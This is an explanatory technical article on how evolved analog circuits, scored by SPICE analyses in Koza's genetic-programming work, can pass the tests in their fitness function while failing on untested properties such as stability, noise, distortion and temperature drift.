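# Evolved analog circuits that pass the tests in their fitness function and fail the ones left out

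## What does a circuit simulator measure, and how does evolution use it?

An analog circuit works on voltages and currents that vary smoothly, like the signal from a microphone, while a digital circuit works on ones and zeros. Human specialists design most analog circuits, and the work is slow. Since the 1990s, some researchers have tried evolving them instead. A computer generates many random candidate circuits, scores each one, recombines the better ones, and repeats the process for dozens of generations or more. The fitness function is the rule that turns a candidate's measured behaviour into its score.

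Selection puts no direct pressure on unmeasured behaviour, meaning any property that no test in the fitness function depends on. So a circuit can have an excellent score and still hiss, drift with the room temperature or start oscillating once somebody builds it. Satisfying the letter of a score while missing its purpose is usually called specification gaming. Which faults can go undetected depends on the test, which for most evolved circuits is a run of a circuit simulator.

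### What amplifiers and filters are for

An amplifier makes a signal larger, and a filter lets some frequencies through and suppresses the rest. Koza, Bennett and colleagues set out to evolve both, among other circuits, in *The Design of Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming*. They wanted a lowpass filter that passes all frequencies below 1,000 Hz and blocks all those above 2,000 Hz, and an amplifier that multiplies its input by 1,000.

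Engineers judge such circuits on several properties. Gain is the ratio of output to input, usually given in decibels (20 times the base-10 logarithm of the voltage ratio, so a factor of 1,000 is 60 dB). Bandwidth is the range of frequencies over which the gain stays near its full value, and by convention it ends where the gain has fallen by 3 dB, to about 71% of that value. Offset, which Koza and colleagues call bias, is the constant output voltage when the input is zero. Distortion is a change in the shape of the signal. If the input is a pure 1,000 Hz tone, distortion adds tones at 2,000 Hz, 3,000 Hz and so on. Noise is the random fluctuation that the circuit's own components add. A circuit is stable if it settles after a disturbance, and unstable if it starts oscillating by itself or its output goes to the limit of the power supply.

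### One turn of the evolutionary cycle

Koza's method is genetic programming, an evolutionary search over program trees, which here are instructions for building a circuit. Each candidate starts from the same stub, which the group calls an embryo. It contains a signal source, a source resistor, a load resistor, a point where the output is read, and one or more plain wires that the program may alter. The fixed parts also serve as the test fixture, which is the set of sources, loads and probes around a candidate during measurement.

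Running the tree grows the circuit. One function turns a wire into a capacitor, another puts a copy of a component in series with the original, and another adds a connection to ground. Small subtrees of additions and subtractions set the component values on a logarithmic scale that spans ten orders of magnitude. The finished tree determines both the topology (which components connect to which) and the sizing (their numerical values). The output is a netlist, which lists the components, their values and their connections.

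The netlist goes to SPICE, the standard family of circuit simulators. Nagel, who wrote the original program at Berkeley, dates the first paper on it to April 1973. Koza and colleagues had to modify their 217,000-line copy before it would run inside an evolutionary loop.

Now the output has to become a single number. For the lowpass filter, SPICE computed the output voltage at 101 frequencies between 1 Hz and 100,000 Hz, and the fitness function added up the errors:

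F = Σ W(dᵢ, fᵢ) · dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the distance between the actual and the target voltage at frequency fᵢ, and W is a weight. The target was 1 volt in the band to pass and 0 volts in the band to block. An error within tolerance (30 millivolts in the first band, 1 millivolt in the second) had a weight of 1, and a larger error had a weight of 10. Five frequencies between 1,000 and 2,000 Hz did not affect the score. A lower score was better, and zero was an unattainable ideal. Circuits that SPICE could not simulate, including a large majority of the random starting population, received a penalty score of 100 million.

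*Behavioural Synthesis of Analogue Integrated Circuits* (Parish, 2010) describes the standard operators for the next steps, selection and variation. In the oldest selection method, a candidate's chance of becoming a parent equals its share of the population's total fitness (with scores arranged so that higher is better). Crossover cuts a random branch from each of two parent trees and swaps them. Mutation replaces a branch with a new random one, though Koza rarely used it in his early work because crossover already had much the same effect. The offspring form the next generation, and the procedure repeats. In one filter run, the score had fallen to 0.00781 by generation 32, and the voltage was acceptable at every frequency that counted.

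The score is the only information in the cycle about how good a circuit is, a point Parish makes about fitness functions generally. The filter's score is calculated from 101 voltages from one simulation, so any two filters with the same 101 voltages got the same score in that run, even if they differed in other ways.

### What each analysis computes

SPICE solves a set of simultaneous equations that require the currents at every junction to balance. Transistors and diodes make the equations nonlinear, so the program guesses a set of voltages, replaces each nonlinear device with a straight-line approximation at that guess, solves the easier problem, and repeats until two successive answers agree, by default to within about 0.1%. Each type of calculation SPICE can run is called an "analysis". UC Berkeley's manual for SPICE 2G6, an early version, lists three main types: nonlinear DC, nonlinear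 transient and linear AC.

The simplest analysis finds the operating point, the steady voltages and currents with no signal applied. *Ngspice User's Manual* (Vogt, Atkinson and colleagues, 2026), which documents a current open-source member of the family, explains that the program does this by treating every capacitor as a gap and every inductor as a plain wire. This takes only one iterative solution, but Parish considers it the hardest single calculation for the solver, which starts with almost no information about the circuit. Every other analysis has to start with an operating point.

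A DC sweep steps a constant input through several values and records the settled output at each. The simulator solves for a new operating point at every step, so computing time grows with the number of steps, though later steps tend to be easier because each starts from the previous solution. It still treats capacitors as open circuits and inductors as short circuits. Two circuits that differ only in their capacitors therefore have identical DC sweeps, and any score based only on a DC sweep will be the same for both.

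AC analysis brings the capacitors and inductors back into the calculation. The program computes the operating point, replaces the circuit with its linear approximation there, and calculates gain and phase at each frequency. The operating point stays fixed, and the signal is in effect infinitely small. Because a linear model has no limit on output, AC analysis of an amplifier with a gain of 1,000 and a nominal 1-volt input gives an output of 1,000 volts, even if the circuit runs from a 15-volt supply. This is harmless if only the ratio matters. A smooth AC gain curve also doesn't rule out oscillation. Each frequency needs one linear solution, without iteration, and Parish notes that this step always produces an answer once the operating point exists.

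Transient analysis simulates the full nonlinear circuit through time. The program starts from a DC solution and moves forward in small steps, solving the circuit equations iteratively at each one. Each run fixes the temperature, supply, load, input waveform and length of simulated time. A run with a low-amplitude 1,000 Hz tone is therefore evidence only about how the circuit responds to that tone under those conditions.

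Transient analysis also takes the most computation and is the most likely to go wrong. When a time step fails to converge, SPICE shortens it by a factor of eight and tries again, sometimes many times. Parish also lists errors that come with no warning. The default method of numerical integration can add ringing that is not in the circuit, and a step that is too long can skip a short pulse. An engineer who looks at the waveform may catch these errors, but a fitness function uses the simulator's output without checking for them.

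At each frequency, noise analysis computes how much each component's random fluctuation contributes at the output, adds the contributions, and converts the total into an equivalent noise at the input. The operating point again stays fixed, and the analysis takes about as much computation as an AC analysis. It does not include interference from outside the circuit.

In ngspice, temperature is a property of the whole circuit. Each analysis runs at one fixed temperature, 27 °C by default. A temperature sweep repeats the DC solution at several temperatures, which shows how the steady voltages drift. The manual's example sweeps from 25 to 49 °C in steps of 2 °C, which takes 13 solutions. To see how bandwidth or distortion changes, the user has to run the AC or transient analysis again at each temperature.

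The drift can be large. SPICE models contain a saturation current, a constant that scales the current through a transistor, and it depends on absolute temperature as

I(T₁) = I(T₀) · (T₁/T₀)ˣ · exp[ qE(T₁ − T₀) / (kT₁T₀) ]

where q is the electron's charge, k is Boltzmann's constant, E is the energy gap of the semiconductor and x is usually 3. With silicon's gap of about 1.11 electronvolts, going from 27 to 37 °C more than quadruples it. Other terms in the transistor equations offset part of the rise, but the operating point still moves.

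These definitions settle what a single run of each analysis can reveal by itself:

| Analysis | Gain | Bandwidth | Offset | Distortion | Noise | Stability | Temperature drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating point | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| DC sweep | Yes, for constant inputs | No | Yes | Only curvature at constant inputs | No | No | No |
| AC analysis | Yes, for tiny signals | Yes | No | No | No | Not from the gain curve alone | No |
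| Transient analysis | Yes, for the chosen input | Indirectly, from speed of response | Yes | Yes, for the chosen input | Not in an ordinary run | Yes, if the input and run length provoke the fault | No |
| Noise analysis | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Temperature sweep (DC) | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, for steady voltages |

Ngspice has less common analyses that fill some of the gaps. One computes the harmonics that a small signal produces, for the device models that support it. Another searches for the poles of the linearised circuit, numbers that indicate whether its natural responses die away or grow. Parish based his own fitness function on this pole analysis. Vogt and colleagues warn that the numerical search can miss poles or report too many.

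The 60 dB amplifier of Koza and colleagues shows how the description of one circuit changes with the analysis. The DC sweep gave a gain of 60 dB and a bias of 0.2 volts. A transient analysis at 1,000 Hz gave a gain of 59.7 dB, a bias of 0.18 volts and total harmonic distortion of 0.17%. The AC analysis also gave a gain of 59.7 dB at 1,000 Hz, along with a bandwidth of 79,333 Hz.

Evolution scored this circuit only on a DC sweep, as it did the group's 96 dB amplifier. The score came from five output voltages, with penalties for wrong gain, for bias and for two departures from a straight line. The low distortion is not very surprising, since a circuit with a straight DC response tends to have low distortion at low frequencies. The score did not depend on bandwidth, so the circuit's 79,333 Hz bandwidth was incidental. The published figures for this circuit do not include noise or temperature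 drift.

### Why one cheap analysis

Koza and colleagues scored their filters using only AC analysis, and their amplifier, square-root circuit and controller for a small robot using only DC sweeps. The size of the search explains much of this. Each population held 640,000 circuits, and the amplifier appeared in generation 109. That means about 70 million simulated candidates for one run, counting from generation zero and assuming that every circuit went through SPICE in every generation. The search ran on a cluster of 64 processors at 80 MHz. Even with the work spread perfectly across them, each extra hundredth of a second per candidate would have added about three hours to the run.

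A transient analysis of five cycles of a tone, at 100 time steps per cycle, would have needed 500 iterative solutions, against five for the amplifier's DC sweep. Adding a second or third analysis multiplies the computing time for bad candidates too, and they make up nearly all of the early generations. Žaloudek and Sekanina also name very time-consuming fitness calculation as a primary limit on the complexity of circuits that can be evolved at the transistor level.

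Speed can't be the only reason to prefer DC sweeps to transient runs, though. For the robot controller, the group swept two inputs against each other, each from −4 to +4 volts in steps of 0.2. That required 1,681 DC solutions per candidate, more than the transient run just sketched. A long DC sweep is still easier to simulate, because each solution is a good first guess for the next and there are no time steps to shrink or integration errors to accumulate. Since nobody can inspect 70 million waveforms, reliability probably mattered as well as speed.

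The choice also matched how the designers had stated their problems. A filter's specification is a curve of voltage against frequency, and a square-root circuit's is a curve of output against input, so one sweep looks like a complete test. Parish, writing a decade or so later, still described DC and AC sweeps as perhaps the most common analyses in fitness functions and thought transient simulation less likely to be useful. But Mydlowec and Koza (2000), in *Use of Time-Domain Simulations in Automatic Synthesis of Computational Circuits Using GP*, had already applied transient-style simulation to computational circuits, the family that includes the square-root circuit the earlier work had scored on 21 constant voltages.

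## How can a circuit pass one analysis and fail another?

Each SPICE analysis simplifies the circuit before solving it, so the result doesn't show any fault that depends on what was removed. Textbook circuits are small enough to demonstrate this by hand. For every common fault, there is a working circuit and a broken one with the same or nearly the same score.

### The term that AC analysis leaves out

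AC analysis writes the linearised circuit as a matrix equation and solves it once per frequency:

(G + jωC) · v = i

G contains the conductances of the resistors and linearised transistors, C contains the capacitances and inductances, v is the list of unknown voltages and i is the applied signal. ω is 2π times the frequency and j is the square root of −1. The equations are linear and there are as many of them as unknowns, so the step practically always gives an answer.

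The trouble is what the answer leaves out. If someone switches on a sine wave of amplitude 1 at the input of a real linear circuit, the output has two parts:

v(t) = |H(jω)| · sin(ωt + φ) + K · e^(pt)

H is the transfer function, the ratio of output to input. The first term is the response that the input forces. The second is the circuit's natural response, and its size K depends on the starting conditions. The number p is a pole, a value of s at which the matrix G + sC has no inverse. A circuit with several poles has one natural-response term for each, and a pair of complex poles gives a sine wave that grows or shrinks.

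AC analysis computes only the first term. That is enough if the second term dies away, which happens when p has a negative real part. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Stability*, a chapter of a textbook on feedback, states that a linear system is stable if and only if all its poles have negative real parts. If one pole has a positive real part, the second term grows until it is much larger than the first. The AC result is then still a correct solution of the equations, but for a steady state that the built circuit never reaches.

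In principle, the matrix equation can lack a solution, but only if a pole lies exactly at jω for a frequency in the sweep. A pole with a positive real part makes the circuit unstable, but it lies away from those points and so causes no error message.

### Latching

Take an amplifier with a gain of 1,000 and a bandwidth of 1 kHz, and write ω₀ for 2π × 1,000 per second. Feed 0.9% of the output back so that it subtracts from the input, and the transfer function becomes

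H₁ = 1000 / (1 + s/ω₀ + 9) = 1000 / (10 + s/ω₀)

Now feed back 1.1% instead, connected the wrong way round so that it adds to the input:

H₂ = 1000 / (1 + s/ω₀ − 11) = 1000 / (−10 + s/ω₀)

Both have magnitude 1000/√(100 + (ω/ω₀)²), so their gain is 40 dB at low frequencies, 37 dB at 10 kHz and 20 dB at 100 kHz. A fitness function that scores gain in decibels gives them the same score at any set of frequencies.

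The first circuit has its pole at −10ω₀, so a disturbance shrinks by a factor of e every 16 microseconds. The second has its pole at +10ω₀, so a disturbance grows by the same factor in the same time. In the linear model, 1 microvolt becomes 10 volts in about 0.26 milliseconds. A real output stops at the supply voltage and stays there regardless of the input, which engineers call latching. A one-pole circuit with positive feedback latches when the gain around the loop exceeds 1, and here it is 11.

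The difference does appear in the phase. At low frequencies the first output is in step with the input, and it falls up to 90° behind as frequency rises. The second output starts inverted, at −180°, and moves to −90°. An ordinary inverting amplifier also starts at −180° but moves the other way, to −270°. An engineer who looked at the phase plot might well notice the difference, but it doesn't affect a score computed from the gain curve.

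A DC sweep can also miss the fault. Suppose the amplifier's output levels off smoothly at ±10 volts. The steady voltages of the latching circuit then satisfy

v_out = 10 · tanh(100·v_in + 1.1·v_out)

With no input, this circuit has three solutions, at 0 volts and very nearly +10 and −10 volts. The outer two are stable and the middle one is unstable. Parish explains that SPICE starts its search with every node at zero volts, except those connected directly to a source, and zero is where the unstable solution is. According to *Achieving Accurate Results with a Circuit Simulator*, the solver's method is guaranteed to find a solution if it starts near enough, provided that the component equations are smooth and the solution is isolated. At an input of 1 millivolt, the first iteration from zero gives −0.101 volts, and the unstable solution is −0.100 volts. A sweep over a few millivolts would trace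 a straight line with a gain of −100.

Vogt and colleagues warn that circuits with positive feedback probably won't converge in DC analysis unless the user gives the program a hint about the desired state. A candidate that fails to converge gets the penalty score, so some latching circuits drop out of the population by accident, but this isn't a reliable way to remove them.

Transient analysis can miss the instability because it starts from the DC solution. If that solution is the balanced one and nothing disturbs it, the simulated output can stay at zero indefinitely, because an ordinary transient run has no random noise. A physical circuit always has some noise, which MIT OpenCourseWare notes is enough to start the runaway with no input. The simulated circuit needs a deliberate disturbance. The electronics website All About Circuits recommends closing the feedback loop, applying a square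 wave with fast edges and watching for overshoot.

Even the kick can fail to reveal the instability if the time steps are too long. Backward Euler, one of the three integration methods that Parish lists for SPICE, multiplies a small deviation by 1/(1 − hp) at each step of length h. For the latching circuit and a fixed step of 50 microseconds, this factor is −0.47, so the simulated deviation shrinks by about half at each step when it should grow 23-fold. The default method, trapezoidal integration, does not have this flaw.

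### Oscillation

Negative feedback can go wrong too, because signals take time to travel round the loop. The circuit corrects its error late, overcorrects, and then has to correct the overcorrection. The standard example in the MIT chapter is a loop with three equal poles:

L(s) = a / (1 + s/ω₀)³

Here a is the DC loop gain, the factor by which a steady signal is multiplied in one trip round the loop. Each of the three stages adds a phase lag that increases with frequency. At √3·ω₀, each stage delays the signal by 60° and halves its amplitude. Together the three stages invert the signal, so negative feedback becomes positive, and reduce its amplitude to an eighth. If a is exactly 8, the signal returns at its original size and the circuit oscillates steadily. If a is above 8, the oscillation grows.

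The poles come from setting 1 + L(s) to zero:

s = ω₀ · (−1 + ∛a · (½ ± j·√3/2)), together with a third pole that is always negative

For a loop gain of 20, the pair is at (0.36 ± 2.35j)·ω₀. With ω₀ at 1 kHz, this produces a tone of about 2.35 kHz whose amplitude grows by a factor of 2.6 every cycle. In the linear model, it goes from 1 microvolt to 10 volts in 17 cycles, or about 7 milliseconds. The nonlinearity of the transistors then stops the growth, and the output either sticks at a limit or oscillates at a constant amplitude.

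Suppose this loop consists of an amplifier with a gain of 2,000 and 1% feedback. Its nominal closed-loop gain is 2000/21, or 39.6 dB. A DC sweep ignores the capacitors, and therefore all the delay, so the output is a straight line with the right slope. An AC sweep that ends at 100 Hz shows a gain that is flat to within about 0.01 dB, and even at 500 Hz the gain has risen by only 0.3 dB. These results look like those of a normal amplifier. According to the lecture manual in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Electronic Feedback Systems*, measurements of the loop at isolated frequencies usually cannot settle whether a circuit is stable, because stability depends on the loop's behaviour at all frequencies.

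Extending the sweep helps, but only to a degree. The gain of the oscillating amplifier peaks at about 2.3 kHz, 9.1 dB above its low-frequency value. Texas Instruments' *Solving Op Amp Stability* (2015) lists such peaking as a warning sign, along with rapid changes in phase. But when the loop gain is reduced to 4, the circuit is stable and its peak is higher, at 9.6 dB. After a disturbance it rings, with each cycle about 40% as large as the last, and then settles. A fitness function that penalised peaking would therefore score the stable amplifier worse than the oscillating one.

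The phase again differs, falling by a total of 270° in the stable circuit and rising by a net 90° in the unstable one. On a plot that wraps angles at ±180°, both end at the same angle, so the fault shows only in the path between the start and end points.

An AC analysis that includes phase and covers enough frequencies can therefore detect instability, but only at the operating point where it was run. All About Circuits calls this dependence on one operating point "a serious flaw", because a real signal shifts the circuit's voltages and currents, which changes the loop gain. In a single-transistor stage, the gain is proportional to the current. With a gain of 6 at rest, the three-pole loop is stable, but a strong signal that doubles the transistor's current raises the loop gain to 12, and the circuit can start oscillating at the top of each swing.

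Component values matter as well as their ratios. Analog Devices' *intro to analyzing op amp stability in ltspice part 1 of 7* starts with an amplifier whose gain depends on the ratio of two 5-kilohm resistors and whose output rings badly in a transient simulation. The next step is to rerun the simulation with two 250-ohm resistors, which leave the signal gain unchanged. Smaller resistors are worth trying because the resistors and the small capacitance at the amplifier's input together add a delay. With 10 picofarads, that delay matters from about 6 MHz upwards for the larger resistors and from 127 MHz for the smaller ones.

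### Distortion and slow response

Distortion, unlike oscillation, is absent from the AC equations, because they replace each transistor's curve with a straight line and distortion comes from the curvature. *Synopsis of Small-Signal AC Analysis*, part of the documentation for the commercial simulator SIMetrix, notes that a nonlinear circuit can produce subharmonics, at fractions of the input frequency, as well as harmonics.

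The usual input stage of an amplifier is a differential pair, two matched transistors that share a fixed current I. The difference between their two currents is

i = I · tanh(v / 2V_T)

where v is the input voltage and V_T is kT/q, which is 25.9 millivolts at 27 °C. The tanh curve is straight near zero and flattens out at both ends. AC analysis uses only its slope at zero, I/2V_T, so the computed gain is the same for an input of 1 microvolt or 1 volt.

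To find the distortion, expand the curve as x − x³/3. Cubing a sine wave produces a wave at three times its frequency, and for an input of amplitude A the size of this third harmonic relative to the wanted signal is approximately

(1/12) · (A / 2V_T)²

That gives 0.003% at 1 millivolt, 0.31% at 10 millivolts and about 1.2% at 20 millivolts. The percentage grows with the square of the amplitude until the approximation no longer holds. The result is worse with two tones at once. If the input contains 1,000 Hz and 1,100 Hz tones, each at 10 millivolts, the same cubic term creates new tones at 900 and 1,200 Hz, each with nearly 1% of the amplitude of the originals.

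A single transistor follows an exponential curve, while a differential pair follows a tanh. The right current gives the transistor exactly the same slope at the operating point as the pair, and therefore the same AC gain and the same AC score. But with a 10-millivolt input, the transistor's second harmonic is nearly 10%, and its distortion is about thirty times the pair's.

A DC sweep can detect this curvature if it covers a wide enough input range. At the ends of a ±10 millivolt sweep, the differential pair's output falls about 1.2% short of a straight line. At the ends of a ±1 millivolt sweep, the shortfall is about 0.012%, which is smaller than the solver's default tolerance of 0.1%.

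The flat ends of the tanh curve also make the amplifier respond too slowly to large signals. The pair can't deliver more than its total current I. If that current has to charge a capacitor C, the output voltage can't change faster than I/C volts per second, a limit called the slew rate. With 10 microamps, 100 picofarads and full feedback, so that the overall gain is 1, AC analysis gives a bandwidth of 308 kHz. But the slew rate is 0.1 volts per microsecond, and a sine wave with an amplitude of 5 volts exceeds it at any frequency above 3.2 kHz, so the usable bandwidth for that signal is about a hundredth of the AC figure. A DC sweep doesn't reveal the fault either, because it gives the capacitor unlimited time to charge.

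### Noise

The thermal motion of electrons in a resistor generates a small random voltage. This noise is √(4kTR) volts per root hertz, so the total grows with the square root of the bandwidth. At 27 °C, a 1-kilohm resistor produces about 4 nanovolts per root hertz and a 1-megohm resistor about 129.

In an inverting amplifier, the ideal gain is −R₂/R₁, where R₁ is the input resistor and R₂ is the feedback resistor. Values of 1 kilohm and 100 kilohms give a gain of −100, and so do 1 megohm and 100 megohms. DC, AC and ordinary transient analysis leave out resistor noise, so the two versions get the same score. Over a bandwidth of 20 kHz, the resistors add about 58 microvolts of noise at the output in the first version and 1.8 millivolts in the second. An input signal of 100 microvolts comes out at 10 millivolts in either version, which is over 170 times the noise in the first and between five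 and six times the noise in the second.

SPICE calculates noise only if someone requests it. The Star-Hspice Manual's *AC Sweep and Signal Analysis* (1998), which covers a commercial relative of SPICE, lists noise and distortion as separate commands that accompany the AC sweep. The noise analysis in ngspice also integrates its result over the chosen frequency range to give a total voltage, which would be easy to include in a fitness function.

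High resistances cause a further problem that may not show up even in the right analysis. One picofarad of stray capacitance across the 100-megohm resistor cuts the bandwidth to 1.6 kHz. That much capacitance is hard to avoid in a built circuit, but the simulation leaves it out unless the netlist includes it.

### Temperature

Temperature affects the current through a transistor far more than it affects most component properties. At a fixed base voltage, the current rises less steeply with temperature than the saturation current does, because V_T in the exponent rises too. Warming a silicon transistor from 27 to 57 °C multiplies the current by about 8 with 0.6 volts on the base, and by nearly 10 with 0.55 volts.

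Suppose this transistor carries 1 milliamp at 27 °C through a 5-kilohm load, with a 10-volt supply. The load drops 5 volts, the output sits in the middle of its range, and the gain is about 193. At 37 °C the current doubles. The load would then need to drop the full 10 volts, so the output gets stuck near zero and the circuit stops amplifying.

The usual fix is a resistor between the transistor's emitter and ground. If the resistor drops 1 volt, any increase in current raises the emitter's voltage and partly shuts the transistor off. The same 30-degree rise then changes the current by about 6%. A large capacitor across the resistor lets the signal bypass it, restoring the full gain at signal frequencies. The circuits with and without the resistor then have practically the same AC response at 27 °C, but the one without it fails on a warm day.

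### Neglect and trade

Selecting circuits by a score that does not depend on some property can still affect that property. This can go wrong in two ways, which call for different remedies.

In neglect, the fitness function doesn't select for or against a property, so the property can take any value. Resistor noise is an example. Multiplying every resistance in a circuit by a thousand and dividing every capacitance by a thousand raises the noise but leaves the voltage gain unchanged at every frequency. Koza and colleagues let component values range over ten orders of magnitude, which allows noise voltage to vary by a factor of 100,000. In practice, the test fixture's fixed source and load resistors narrow this range, because a network of megohms loses most of its signal into a one-kilohm load. Within the remaining range, noise doesn't affect the score. A neglected property can also turn out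 well, as did the 79,333 Hz bandwidth of the group's DC-scored amplifier.

In a trade, the scored property improves at the expense of the unscored one. Here selection itself makes the circuit worse. Negative feedback is the classic case. Slides from a Texas A&M course, Texas A&M University's *Op-Amps Stability and Frequency Compensation Techniques*, credit it with steadier gain and less nonlinearity and list potential stability problems as part of the price. For the loop with three equal poles the exchange looks like this:

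| DC loop gain | Shortfall from ideal gain | Real part of the pole pair | After a small disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −0.50 ω₀ | Settles quickly |
| 4 | 20% | −0.21 ω₀ | Rings, then settles |
| 8 | 11% | 0 | Oscillates at constant size |
| 20 | 4.8% | +0.36 ω₀ | Oscillation grows |
| 64 | 1.5% | +1.00 ω₀ | Oscillation grows faster |

When a fitness function rewards accurate DC gain, the score improves with each row down the table. No term in the function changes at a loop gain of 8, so nothing in it stops the search there.

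The limit of 8 applies only when the three poles are equal. Designers usually avoid it by adding a capacitor that makes one stage much slower than the others. If one pole is a hundred times slower than the other two, the loop gain can reach 204 before the circuit oscillates. Evolution could add the same capacitor, but a score based on a DC sweep would not reward it, and a score that also rewarded bandwidth would penalize it.

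Positive feedback involves a similar trade-off. If an amplifier with a gain of 1,000 has a positive loop gain of 0.9, its overall gain rises to 10,000. Selection for high gain will favour this 20 dB increase, which takes only a resistor or two. But the bandwidth falls tenfold, and the circuit is now close to latching. A 1% rise in the amplifier's own gain raises the overall gain by 11%, and a 12% rise, which a warm room could cause, pushes the loop gain past 1.

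The emitter resistor is a third example, and perhaps the one most likely to matter in a search that rewards gain. It protects the circuit against temperature changes, but without a bypass capacitor it cuts the gain from 193 to about 5. Adding the capacitor does not restore any of the gain in a DC sweep. Any mutation or crossover that removes the resistor multiplies the gain almost fortyfold, but the current, which had drifted 6% over 30 degrees, then changes eightfold over the same range.

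One faulty circuit is weak evidence of whether neglect or a trade caused its failure, but comparing many runs can help tell them apart. If neglect is the cause, the unmeasured property should vary from run to run with little relation to the score. If a trade is the cause, the property should get worse as the score improves, and a longer search or a larger population should make it worse.

The remedies differ for the same reason. If the search merely neglects noise and one run in five happens to produce a quiet enough circuit, checking the winners afterwards takes about five runs per usable design. That may well take less computation than running a noise analysis on millions of candidates. If the search raises the score by making an untested property worse, checking afterwards mostly produces rejections, since every run heads in the same direction and the best-scoring candidates tend to have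 the fault. That property then has to affect the score during the search.

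## What did scoring on a DC sweep alone produce?

An operational amplifier, or op amp, has far more gain than users need directly. They feed part of the output back to the input, which lowers the gain to a chosen value and makes it steadier. A DC sweep is a quick way to measure the full gain. *Design of a high-gain operational amplifier and other circuits* (Koza, Andre and colleagues, 1997) describes an op amp evolved using only this test. Its gain was 96.2 dB, or 64,860 times.

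The run had a population of 640,000 and produced its best circuit in generation 86, after roughly 56 million candidates. The paper also gives measurements of a circuit from generation 50, so readers can see how the unscored properties changed as the score improved.

### Gain went up and bandwidth went down

For each candidate, SPICE computed the output at five constant input voltages. The fitness function turned these into four penalties and added them up, so a lower score was better:

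F = (1,000,000 − A) + 0.1·|b| + N₁ + N₂

A is the gain, b is the bias (the output voltage with no input), and N₁ and N₂ measure how far the response departs from a straight line. The target gain was 1,000,000, or 120 dB, which the run never came near. The published figures for the two circuits are:

| | Generation 50 | Generation 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 89.7 dB (about 30,500 times) | 96.2 dB (64,860 times) |
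| Bias | 9.77 V | 7.44 V |
| Distortion at 1 kHz | 6.29% | 7.07% |
| 3 dB bandwidth | 2,300 Hz | 1,078.4 Hz |

The gain slightly more than doubled, while the bandwidth fell by slightly more than half. Their product, calculated here from the published figures and not reported in the paper, is about 70 MHz for both circuits. The products agree to within the rounding of those figures, so the added gain came with a proportional loss of bandwidth.

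A simple amplifier stage behaves this way. If a transistor delivers a current of g amps per volt of input into a resistance R, the gain is gR. If a capacitance C sits across that resistance, the bandwidth is 1/(2πRC). Their product, g/(2πC), does not depend on R, so a change that doubles R doubles the gain and halves the bandwidth. A DC sweep measures only the gain, so the change looks like a pure improvement.

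The improvement is also limited to low frequencies. If each circuit has a single dominant pole, the gain at 1 kHz rose from about 28,000 to 47,600 over the 36 generations, while the gain at 20 kHz, near the upper limit of human hearing, stayed at about 3,490.

Selection seems to have traded performance on the omitted tests for a better DC score, not merely neglected it. Two circuits from one run are weak evidence by themselves, but the match is close and a standard mechanism would explain it.

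### The bias counted, but hardly at all

The score included bias but not bandwidth. The bias still ended up at 7.44 volts, which would be a serious fault in an amplifier used at full gain. On a 15-volt supply, for instance, the output would sit about halfway to the positive limit with no input signal.

The weights explain why selection did so little about it. The best circuit's published score was 938,427.3, and the formula allows a rough breakdown. This is again arithmetic on the published numbers, and it assumes that the sweep gave the same gain of 64,860:

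| Penalty | Amount | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Gain shortfall | 935,140 | 99.65% |
| Two nonlinearity terms together | about 3,287 | 0.35% |
| Bias, if counted in volts | about 0.74 | less than 0.0001% |

Removing the bias completely would have improved the score by 0.74, less than the 1 point gained by raising the gain from 64,860 to 64,861. Any mutation that added even 0.0001 dB of gain therefore improved the score more than perfectly centring the output would have. The weight on bias would have had to be about 6,500 times larger for one volt of bias to affect the score as much as 1% of the gain.

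If the program counted the bias in millivolts, the penalty would be 744. That is still under 0.1% of the score, and a 1% increase in gain would roughly offset it.

The bias fell by 2.33 volts between generations 50 and 86. But this contributed only about 0.23 points to the score, while the extra gain over the same period contributed about 34,000. Selection for low bias is therefore very unlikely to have caused the fall. It may have been a side effect of whatever raised the gain, or chance.

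The nonlinearity terms had more influence, though not much. If they are in the same units as the gain, a mutation that raised the gain by 10% would have improved the score even if it almost tripled both terms. So it isn't surprising that distortion rose from 6.29% to 7.07% while the score improved. The distortion figure also comes from a 1 kHz tone and the penalties from constant voltages, so one can change without the other.

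Much of this comes from the choice of units. If the function had measured the gain shortfall in decibels, the shortfall would have been 23.8 and the bias penalty still 0.74, or about 3% of the two combined. That is a weak pressure, but thousands of times stronger than the real one. Telling which of the scored properties selection acted on therefore also requires the weight and typical size of each term, and the sizes change during a run. If the search had come close to its target gain, the gain term would have shrunk and the others would have started to matter.

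### The stated sweep range does not fit the gain

According to the paper, the sweep ran from −10 to +10 millivolts. At a gain of 64,860, an input of 10 millivolts would produce an output of about 649 volts. Small transistor circuits usually run on supplies of 15 volts or less, and such an amplifier's output can't exceed its supply voltage.

Clipping doesn't resolve the problem. If the supplies were +15 and −15 volts and the output stopped at those limits, it could change by at most 30 volts over the 20 millivolts of input. The sweep would therefore give an overall gain of at most 1,500, or 63.5 dB. The gain penalty alone would have been at least 998,500, which is more than the whole published score.

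The most likely explanation is that the real range was much narrower. A sweep of ±0.1 millivolts would move the output by about 6.5 volts either way, which fits within 15 volts even with the bias of 7.44 volts. The same group had evolved an amplifier with a gain of 1,000 the year before, and a sweep of ±10 millivolts would suit that circuit, giving outputs of ±10 volts. The group may have carried the number over from that work, but this is a guess.

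The companion publications don't resolve the discrepancy. The abstract of *Evolution Using Genetic Programming of a Low-Distortion 96 Decibel Operational Amplifier* (Koza, Bennett and colleagues, 1997) repeats the gain of 64,860 but gives no sweep range. The group's 1999 chapter on the smaller amplifier describes the sweep only as covering "several different DC input voltages".

The sweep range matters to anyone who wants to repeat the experiment. With ±15-volt supplies and a ±10-millivolt sweep, the fitness function would stop rewarding gain above about 1,500, so the run would be optimizing for something different. The range also determines how much curvature the nonlinearity terms can detect, since a sweep that moves the output by only a few volts leaves the rest of the output range untested.

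### The 60 dB amplifier and its "good frequency generalization"

The smaller amplifier had a target gain of 1,000. *Evolution of a Low-Distortion, Low-Bias 60 Decibel Op Amp* (Koza, Andre and colleagues, July 1996) and *Evolution of a 60 Decibel op amp using genetic programming* (Bennett, Koza and colleagues, October 1996) both present it, and both abstracts credit it with "good frequency generalization". In machine learning, generalization means good performance on cases outside the training set. The training set here consisted of constant voltages, so the claim is that the amplifier also works on signals that vary.

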